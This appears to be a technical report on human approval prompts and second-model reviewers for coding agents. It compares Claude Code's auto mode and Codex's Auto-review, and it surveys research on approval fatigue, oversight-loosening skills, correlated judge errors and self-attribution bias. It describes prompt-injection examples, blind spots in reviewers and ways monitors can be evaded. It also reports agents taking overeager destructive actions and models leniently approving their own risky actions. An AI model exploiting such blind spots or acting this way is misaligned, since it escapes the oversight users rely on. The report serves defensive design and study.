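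The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

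With this many testers, chance can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but it is less clear how far the result applies outside the study. Anthropic designed the experiment and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a temporary environment with none of their own code or data at risk, so they had little reason to study every command. A developer connected to a live database might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than a developer with a deadline.

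The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often a check would block safe ones, and a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. The result is good evidence that people often approve a dangerous command when it arrives among routine ones, and Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real use suggested the same. The 13.6% figure, however, is specific to this study.

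### What developers say about their own habits

Surveys by university researchers suggest that approval without close reading is also common at work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share was lowest for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and was 36% for internet access and connected tools.

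Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two checks cover different things, because an agent can read a private key or delete a database without leaving a trace in the code it writes. Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that diffs help by giving people something concrete to check.

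Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. They suggest that some developers may watch the agent's output and interrupt it when necessary instead of studying each request, but the survey can't confirm this. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

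In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes bypasses permissions, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look harder at risky requests, namely those to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

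Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behavior, so they probably overstate how careful those people are. The share who say they read requests carefully is more than three times the share of Anthropic's testers who stopped the dangerous command, although the people and settings were different. Wu and colleagues also kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, rushed and suspicious ones. Approving quickly isn't always a mistake, since someone who has approved the same test command all morning gains little from reading it again. The 64% therefore reflects a habit and can't be treated as an error rate.

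### Skills that tell the agent not to ask

An agent sometimes doesn't ask for approval because a file it loaded contains an instruction not to. A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million English-language skills from GitHub for instructions that reduce human oversight, such as telling the agent to publish a change without confirmation. About 88,000 skills, or one in seventeen, contained at least one. In a sample of these instructions that they labeled by hand, 70.1% applied unconditionally and the rest only in particular situations, such as automated test runs. Instructions to increase oversight were more common, appearing in 16.9% of skills.

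Most of the instructions that loosen oversight seem to be there for convenience. The most common type has the agent run a command with an option that turns off the program's own prompts. But these instructions are more common in skills where a mistake can do more harm. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that run shell code, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing one.

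Companies that screen skills with existing tools will miss many of these lines. Sanko and Tian tested two open-source scanners, from Cisco and NVIDIA, which mainly look for malicious content. The better one, with help from a language model, caught 46% of the loosening instructions, but almost three-quarters of its flags were wrong, including some on lines that told the agent to be more careful. When Sanko and Tian asked the same language model specifically about oversight, it caught 61%, and 71% of its flags were right.

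The count of 88,000 is rough. A keyword search selected the candidate lines, and Sanko and Tian estimate that it found only about a third of the loosening instructions. A classifier, which also makes errors, then labeled most of the candidates. Sanko and Tian studied only the text of the skills, so they don't know how often agents follow these instructions.

A skill can't remove a prompt that the harness enforces. Claude Code, for example, applies its permission rules whatever the agent's instructions are. But a skill can discourage the agent from asking questions that no rule requires, or tell it to run a command with an option that skips another program's checks. If the user has already allowed all Git commits, that rule also allows commits that skip the project's automatic checks.

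### Which actions merit a prompt

OpenAI says it wants its own developers to move quickly on low-risk actions while higher-risk actions stay explicit. Wu and colleagues propose a similar division, in which low-risk actions proceed, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. Teams can set this up in Claude Code with allow, ask and deny rules.

Approval prompts are best suited to actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people, especially when the user has relevant information that the software lacks. Examples include changing a production system, deleting branches on a shared server, paying for something and sending a message in the user's name. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite the result of its experiment. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before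 changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Ordinary edits to a version-controlled project rarely need a prompt, because the user can review and reverse them later.

Actions that nobody should approve need a firm block instead of a prompt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. For people who have already decided, a deny rule backed by the sandbox applies their decision every time, while a prompt only adds a chance to click yes by mistake.

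The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% later, which suggests that showing fewer prompts may help people read the ones that remain. This evidence is indirect, and Wu and colleagues list the effect of repeated requests on attention as a hypothesis for future research. Because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on, prompts probably also need to be more informative. For instance, a request to delete branches could list each branch and who last worked on it. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether an action can be undone and how. Neither survey tested whether changes like these lead to better decisions.

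Writing rules in advance doesn't solve the problem if most of them still trigger an approval prompt. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own policies blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. A team is likely to do better with a few ask rules, plus deny rules for whatever it has already decided against.

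The team should also decide together which actions need approval. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1%. If each developer chooses the settings alone, the same risky action may need approval on one person's computer and run without it on another's.

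## Letting a second model approve actions

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a reviewer model decide on many actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. The companies differ in which actions the model reviews and how much of the session it sees, and both affect which dangers it can detect.

### How auto mode handles an action

Auto mode in Claude Code checks what the agent reads as well as what it does. Suppose a user asks the agent to update a software library, and the agent fetches a web page with the release notes. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, a scanner on Anthropic's servers, called the prompt-injection probe, examines the page before the agent receives it. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and keep to the user's request. The probe doesn't remove anything, so the agent still reads the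 hostile text and could follow it.

When the agent proposes an action, the harness compares it with the user's rules. If a rule matches, the harness usually applies it without consulting the reviewer model, so even a narrow allow rule can let a destructive command skip review. Anthropic's classifyAllShell setting prevents this by suspending every allow rule for shell commands while auto mode is on, so each of those commands must wait for the reviewer.

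If no rule applies, the harness allows most reads and most edits inside the project folder. But the first time the agent reads a file outside the project, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow such reads. Edits to protected files, such as Git hooks and shell startup files, go to the reviewer even when an allow rule covers them. A command that would delete the user's home folder triggers a prompt in the terminal, and Claude Code blocks the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

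Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which works in up to two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run. If the model flags an action, it gets the same text again, except that the final instruction now tells it to reason carefully before deciding.

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can overturn false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. This is why, in Anthropic's launch test, the full review blocked far fewer harmless actions than the first stage alone but missed more of the overeager ones. Splitting the review also saves money, because only flagged actions need the longer answer and the server can reuse most of the work from the first stage.

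### The rules the reviewer applies

The reviewer's prompt is fixed except for slots where customers add their own policy. The fixed part tells the reviewer to judge an action by its effect, whatever the wording of the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to evaluate the script. If the agent chains several commands together, the chain counts as one action.

The reviewer also has to distinguish destinations that belong to the user from external ones. By default, it treats only the project folder and the remote servers already configured for the project's code as trusted. Companies can describe their other repositories, domains and storage in ordinary prose. Until they do, the reviewer may block routine work, such as saving a file to the team's own cloud storage.

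Blocking rules can be hard or soft. A hard rule applies whatever the user says, and the built-in one blocks data exfiltration, which means sending private data to an outside destination. Soft rules block destructive actions, such as force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, unless there is a written exception or the user explicitly requests the action.

Companies could easily overestimate how much a soft rule protects them. A developer's personal exception can override a soft rule set by the company, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the permission system for anything that must never run. An administrator can also remove protections by accident, because a custom list of soft rules replaces the built-in list unless it contains the placeholder "$defaults". An administrator who adds one rule and forgets the placeholder loses the built-in rules against force-pushes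 and production deployments.

Anthropic has also changed the built-in rules. At launch, more than 20 rules blocked actions, including pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. Anthropic now lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action, but it allows pushes to any branch of the current repository, including the main one. The reviewer still checks what each push contains, and it assesses pushes to branches with names like "production" separately. A team that wants a person to approve ordinary pushes now needs an ask rule.

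### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from read-only lookups, and the project's CLAUDE.md file, where teams write standing instructions for the agent. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of tool calls.

Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent's arguments can't influence the reviewer, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. It removes tool results because hostile text enters a session through them. Suppose a file instructs the agent to upload the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The reviewer doesn't receive the file, but it still has enough reason to block the upload, because the passwords would go to an outside address that the user never mentioned.

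Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on the test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published no figures for these variants, and the test set was small, so the comparison is weak evidence that the chosen combination is best.

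Without tool results, the reviewer often can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. It also can't use the output of a command that shows whether a repository is public. It blocks some deletions because the command specifies its target with a variable whose value the reviewer can't see. The agent can then try again with the full path written out.

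Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by having the harness give the reviewer facts directly. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the project and reports to the reviewer whether any such work exists. Companies can also write a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at set moments, to attach a note about a tool's result. A hook that copies raw output into the note could expose the reviewer to hostile text again.

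An attacker may also be able to influence the reviewer through CLAUDE.md. The reviewer ignores auto mode settings stored in a project, because a stranger's repository could otherwise supply its own exceptions. But it does read CLAUDE.md, which usually comes with the project too, so it makes sense to check that file before starting auto mode in unfamiliar code.

The reviewer's most serious blind spot is code that was already in the project. It can evaluate a script the agent wrote during the session, because the text appears in a tool call, but when the agent runs a script that someone else wrote, the reviewer may see little more than the script's name.

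### Reading consent from the conversation

The reviewer reads what the user wrote to decide whether the user has authorized an action. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. To clear a soft block, the user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" leaves the block in place because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user makes clear that it is a standing permission.

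Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks matching actions even when the default rules would allow them. Only the user can lift such a limit, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met.

These limits can disappear in a long session. Claude Code doesn't store them as rules, so the reviewer has to find them in the conversation each time. When the conversation gets too long, the harness condenses older messages, and the one containing the limit may be lost. This removes the protection without anyone noticing, which is worse than the extra block that results from losing an old approval. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any limit that has to hold.

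Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This saves time, but it gives the reviewer fewer clear statements of what the user wants, so the reviewer can more easily mistake a vague remark for consent.

### Checks on subagents

An agent can delegate part of a job to a subagent, which works in its own conversation. There, the main agent's instructions replace the user's messages, so anything the main agent asks for would look authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, when the reviewer can still compare it with what the user wrote.

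Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the usual checks. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines its full history, because a prompt injection could have redirected it partway through a harmless task. If the reviewer finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the subagent's report but still delivers it. This check can't undo the subagent's actions, and it depends on the main agent acting on the warning. The reviewer now also checks messages that agents send one another.

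Tool calls get less scrutiny in Code Mode, an optional feature in which the agent writes a program that can make several calls. The reviewer checks the program once before it runs and doesn't review the individual calls.

### What happens after a block

When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the decision. In most sessions the reason is only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user can look through the blocked actions and let the agent retry one.

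If the reviewer blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next prompted action. Users can't change these thresholds. Anthropic describes them as a backstop against an agent that keeps attempting something the user wouldn't want.

That backstop has become weaker for scripted runs. In March, Claude Code ended the run when it reached either threshold. Anthropic says Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also gives a compromised or overeager agent more attempts, and a reviewer that sometimes errs may eventually approve a harmful action. A team that runs agents overnight can use a hook to record each refusal and stop the job if there are too many.

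### How the reviewer has changed since March

The reviewer originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5, so the error rates from launch apply to an older model. If Sonnet 5 isn't available, Claude Code usually uses the same model that is running the agent. Users of recent versions can choose the reviewer model.

Anthropic is also moving the review to its servers. At launch, Claude Code sent the reviewer a separate request for each action. With server-side review, the server checks each action as part of the agent's request to the model, so customers who pay by usage don't pay for extra reviewer calls. If the server doesn't support the check for a session, Claude Code sends separate review requests instead. If the server supports it but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses the action. Ten responses in a row without a verdict can end the agent's turn.

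A company that routes its traffic through its own gateway should test whether the gateway cuts off responses, because that can cause harmless actions to fail. It should also ask Anthropic what the server-side reviewer sees, because Anthropic's statement that the reviewer receives no tool results covers only requests that Claude Code sends itself.

Auto mode is now the default on every plan, except for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their sessions start in Manual mode unless someone has chosen another setting. Staff can still switch to auto mode unless the organization disables it.

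### How Auto-review handles a request

With Auto-review, the sandbox stays in force and the reviewer model decides on requests to go beyond it. According to OpenAI, these include running a command outside the sandbox, editing files outside the permitted folders and connecting to a blocked network destination. The reviewer also decides on calls to outside tools that require approval and on the first visit to a website in the browser. The user still gets the prompt when Codex tries to control another application on their computer.

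The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the agent doing the work shouldn't also decide whether to approve its actions, because its training to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Using a separate model call also lets OpenAI test and improve the approval policy separately from the working agent.

OpenAI gives its reviewer much more of the session than Anthropic does. The reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. The only material OpenAI says it withholds is the agent's hidden reasoning.

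With this extra context, the reviewer can check that a job number came from a list of the user's jobs, and it could open an unfamiliar script before approving it. But hostile text in a tool's output can also reach the reviewer, as can the agent's own arguments for an action. Trębacz and colleagues report cases from their testing in which Auto-review was misled into approving commands that the user hadn't authorized. They don't say what misled it, so these cases don't show that tool outputs were responsible.

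The default policy is meant to block actions that expose private data, search for credentials, do lasting damage to security settings or cause serious, irreversible deletion. The reviewer can still approve a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorized it. Companies can add their own policy, which takes precedence over a developer's.

If the reviewer refuses a request, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to try to get the same result another way. The agent can choose a safer alternative or ask the user. After 3 refusals in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews in the same turn, Codex ends the turn.

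The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

Trębacz and colleagues say that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox, for example by adding a folder the agent regularly needs, before making the reviewer more permissive.

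### Which model runs Auto-review

At launch, Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models were better at spotting risk and at working out what the user intended, so the choice of model affects how good the review is.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which model OpenAI uses now. Vaughan (2026), in *Purpose-Built Agent Models*, describes a code change of 16 April that replaced the name "gpt-5.4" with "codex-auto-review". He sees the change as part of a move toward specialized models. But two weeks later Trębacz and colleagues still identified the model as GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the new name may at first have referred to the same model. OpenAI can change the model behind the new name without changing the public code.

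Customers see the same label in their usage reports. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user asked which model the label refers to and whether the choice is fixed. Companies that test Auto-review before adopting it should plan to repeat the tests, because they can't tell from the label when the model has changed.

### How the two designs compare

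| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Most actions that no rule or built-in exception settles, especially shell commands | A request to go beyond the sandbox, a tool call that needs approval or a browser visit to a new site |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, tool calls except read-only lookups, CLAUDE.md and some facts from the harness | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and outputs, and the exact request |
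| What it never sees | The agent's explanations and raw tool results, in requests that Claude Code sends itself | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| After a refusal | The agent looks for a safer way; prompts return after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, except in scripted runs | The agent looks for a safer way or asks; Codex ends the turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Whether the code is open | No, though users can print the built-in rules | Yes, including the default policy |

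The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode covers more of the agent's work than Codex's Auto-review, which relies more on the sandbox. A command that destroys files inside the project folder usually reaches the reviewer in Claude Code but not in Codex, though Claude Code's reviewer judges it with less information. Anyone who combines auto mode with Claude Code's sandbox should check which commands the reviewer still sees when the auto-allow setting is on.

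### Caper and judging a command by its effects

In both products, the reviewer has to predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents Caper, a research system that runs the command first and then judges the result.

They give a standard build command as an example of the problem. A user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile the program. In one project, the command deletes only the build folder. In another, it also deletes the source code and its history, because someone changed the project's build file. The command is the same in both projects, so a reviewer that sees only the command can't tell whether it will delete the source code.

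Caper keeps the project in a container and takes a snapshot before each shell command. It then runs the command with the network off, records what happens and withholds the output from the agent. It condenses the record into a short report of the files the command changed, any passwords or keys it read and any connections it attempted. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record. A reviewer model reads the report along with the conversation and the command. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result and passes the output to the agent. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

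Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first was 682 tasks from the existing benchmark SABER in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. They built the second, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects. Its 102 dangerous tasks each ask the agent to run a tool that does what the user wants but also deletes or overwrites another file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command, and blocking the command in that version is a false alarm.

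They tested Caper in their own harness and also inside Claude Code, where it replaced auto mode's reviewer:

| | Auto mode | Caper inside Claude Code | Caper in the researchers' harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 14.8% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | 62.7% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | 7.8% | 40.2% | 60.8% |
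| Harmless YoloFS-Ext twins blocked | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

On YoloFS-Ext, auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmful commands and 3.9% of the matching harmless ones. It couldn't tell them apart, as its design would suggest when the danger is inside an existing tool. Of the five systems that judged only text, it still allowed the least harm on SABER.

The comparison inside Claude Code is the fairest test of the two designs, because both used the same agent and reviewer model. The gap on YoloFS-Ext is far too large to be chance. On SABER it is smaller, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Caper's clearest advantage on SABER was in preventing information leaks, which occurred in 2.2% of the tasks in that category, compared with 18.5% under auto mode. Auto mode did somewhat better on data destruction, with harm in 13.0% of tasks compared with 18.2% under Caper, although the categories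 are small enough for such differences to be chance.

The researchers tested auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, rather than a Claude model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. Each system attempted each task once. The researchers also designed YoloFS-Ext around the kind of hidden danger that Caper can detect, so the 62.7% is a poor guide to how often auto mode would fail in everyday work. On SABER, they corrected what they considered scoring errors, but Caper also came out ahead under the original scoring.

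A further experiment separated the value of seeing effects from that of reading more text. Using YoloFS-Ext and their own harness, the researchers changed what the same reviewer model received:

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
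| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The prediction came from a model that had read the command and the scripts it called. It prevented about as much harm as observing the command's effects did, which suggests that a reviewer able to open files could catch many hidden dangers. But the reviewer kept flagging harmless tools, and only observation reduced these false alarms. A weaker reviewer model also blocked far fewer harmless commands when given the observed effects, but it didn't prevent more harm.

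The tests also included YoloFS, an earlier system that shows the agent its file changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo any damage. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. These results support OpenAI's argument for putting the decision outside the agent that does the work.

Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve a command, about the same as the reviewer took without the effects report. The snapshot and tracing added about half a second to each approved command. That delay is modest, but the reviewer can't decide until the command finishes, even if it takes ten minutes.

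Wu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write a tool that detects the test environment and does nothing harmful until later. An attacker could also spread the damage over several harmless-looking commands or plant misleading text for the reviewer. The researchers didn't test any of these attacks. Caper also covers only shell commands, so a different check has to catch harmful direct file edits.

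Restoring a snapshot can't undo an effect outside the container, which is why Caper turns the network off. In the earlier branch deletion example, the reviewer would see the command try to contact the shared server, but not which branches it would delete there. The researchers suggest sending such traffic to a stand-in server that records requests and returns placeholder answers. That could reveal what the agent was trying to send, but not how the real server would respond.

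## Deciding whether a reviewer from the same vendor is a second opinion

In both Claude Code and Codex, the same company supplies the agent and the reviewer model. By proposing an action, the agent has in effect already judged it acceptable, so the reviewer adds a second opinion only if it catches the cases where the agent was wrong.

### What can differ between agent and reviewer

A reviewer can be independent of the agent in three ways. It can run as a separate call, with its own instructions. It can be a different model, whose training may have left it with different weaknesses. It can also come from a different company, which chose its own training methods and doesn't profit from the agent's sales. The two shipped designs compare as follows:

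| | Separate call | Different model | Different company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Claude Code) | Yes | Depends on the session, because the default reviewer is Sonnet 5 whichever model runs the agent | No |
| Auto-review (Codex) | Yes | Hard for outsiders to tell, because OpenAI's label for the reviewer doesn't identify the model | No |

By default, Claude Code on Sonnet 5 uses the same model as agent and reviewer, and so does any session that falls back on the agent's own model for review.

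Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating the roles because only the working agent is under pressure to finish the task. Their argument supports using a separate call, but not necessarily a different model or company. A separate call is a good safeguard against overeager actions but a weaker one against honest mistakes. If neither model recognizes that a command will delete shared data, the reviewer will approve it, however neutral the reviewer's instructions are.

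### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose a company runs two reviewers and lets either one block an action. Each misses 17% of dangerous actions, the rate Anthropic reported for auto mode at launch. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%. In practice, an action that fools one reviewer may be more likely to fool the other. The correlation between their errors, written ρ, measures this. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the reviewers always miss the same actions. For two reviewers with the same miss rate p, the share that both miss is:

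p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.029 + 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.83, or about 10%.

| Correlation | Dangerous actions that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 14.2% | 17% |
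| 1 | 17.0% | 0% |

A second reviewer also blocks some harmless actions that the first would allow. If each reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the two together block about 0.8% when their errors are independent and 0.6% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

A weak second check adds little, even if its misses are barely correlated with those of the first. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's works out to about 0.09, but the testers caught only 6 cases that auto mode missed.

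The same reasoning applies to a single reviewer, because it has to catch the agent's mistakes. A miss rate measured on real agent errors includes any blind spots that the agent and reviewer share. Anthropic's 17% miss rate was measured on real overeager actions, so it should reflect some of this overlap, although both the agents and the reviewer have changed since. Miss rates measured on invented test cases may not reflect it at all.

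### How often different models make the same mistake

The largest study of this question, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

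Two studies from 2026 measured how correlated models' errors are when the models act as judges, which is closer to what a reviewer does. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers classify how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that the nine models together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

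Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models from three companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the researchers knew which was better. The models were right about 92% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.68 because the sample was small. At a correlation of 0.56, two reviewers that each miss 17% of cases would both miss almost 11% of them.

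The studies disagree about how much it helps to use a reviewer from a different company. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In the 17% example, even that larger gap would only reduce the share that both reviewers miss from 10.4% to 7.7%. *SynthAVE* also found that changing the prompt added little compared with changing the model family, which is evidence against relying on separate instructions alone.

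A weaker model can be a more independent second reviewer than a strong one. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If such a model missed 34% of dangerous actions, twice as many as the main reviewer, the two together would miss about 7%, which is less than two strong reviewers would miss if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Adding the small model would probably also block many more safe actions, since the small models were wrong about a third of the time overall.

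A majority vote among several reviewers can lose the benefit of their independence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If a company wants to catch more dangerous actions and can tolerate the extra interruptions, it should therefore let any one reviewer block an action, and it should send disagreements to a person.

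None of these experiments asked models to approve an agent's actions, so 0.5 is a plausible value for two modern reviewers, not a measurement of any product. But the results were similar across very different tasks, so it is unsafe to assume that two reviewers are independent.

### Whether models favor their own work

Impartial reviewers can still make correlated errors, but a model might also favor its own output, which researchers call self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether programs would pass particular unit tests, which are small automatic checks with a definite result. Among tests that the programs had failed, GPT-5 wrongly said that a program had passed about 20 times as often when it had written the program as when an unrelated model had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio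 was 1.8.

The 20-fold figure sounds worse than it is. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so it rarely made this mistake with other models' programs, and a small base rate can produce a very large ratio. Difficulty could also explain part of the ratio, because the tests that GPT-5's programs fail are likely to be hard, and GPT-5 may misjudge hard tests whoever wrote the program. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a judge's leniency toward its own wrong answers with its leniency toward wrong answers from an equally capable model. But Pombal and colleagues report that the preference remains after they control for difficulty and the judge's accuracy.

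If a reviewer passes bad code because it recognizes its own style, a reviewer from another model family should help. But if it passes the code because the problem is hard, another model of similar ability may well miss the flaws too.

A different model from the same company may not be neutral either. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families choose between pairs of answers, with no model judging its own text. Support for each family's answers was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for quality using human ratings. Familiarity seems to explain much of it, because the effect shrank by 61% after they controlled for how predictable the text was to each judge. These were older models judging chat answers, so the size of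 the effect may not carry over to a Sonnet model reviewing an Opus model's commands, but it is worth testing whether a similar bias exists there.

A judge can also favor models from other companies. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) similarly reports that models checking solutions accepted wrong answers more often when they were more like the solver. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own solutions and the most from having a model in another family check them.

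Hiding the author's name from a reviewing model doesn't remove its bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced this bias slightly, by about 8%.

### Whether models go easy on their own actions

The strongest evidence for a separate call comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and MATS, a research training program. Ten models rated the risk or correctness of actions in two settings. In one, the action appeared in a new conversation as material from the user. In the other, the model rated the action in the same conversation where it had just taken it. The action was the same in both settings, so any difference in the ratings had to come from how the researchers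 presented it.

Models were often more lenient in the original conversation than in a new one. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve a code change influenced by a prompt injection. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the original one. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

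The leniency also made it harder to tell good code from bad. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, a working patch outscored a failing one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when GPT-5 rated the patch later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. More reasoning didn't reliably help.

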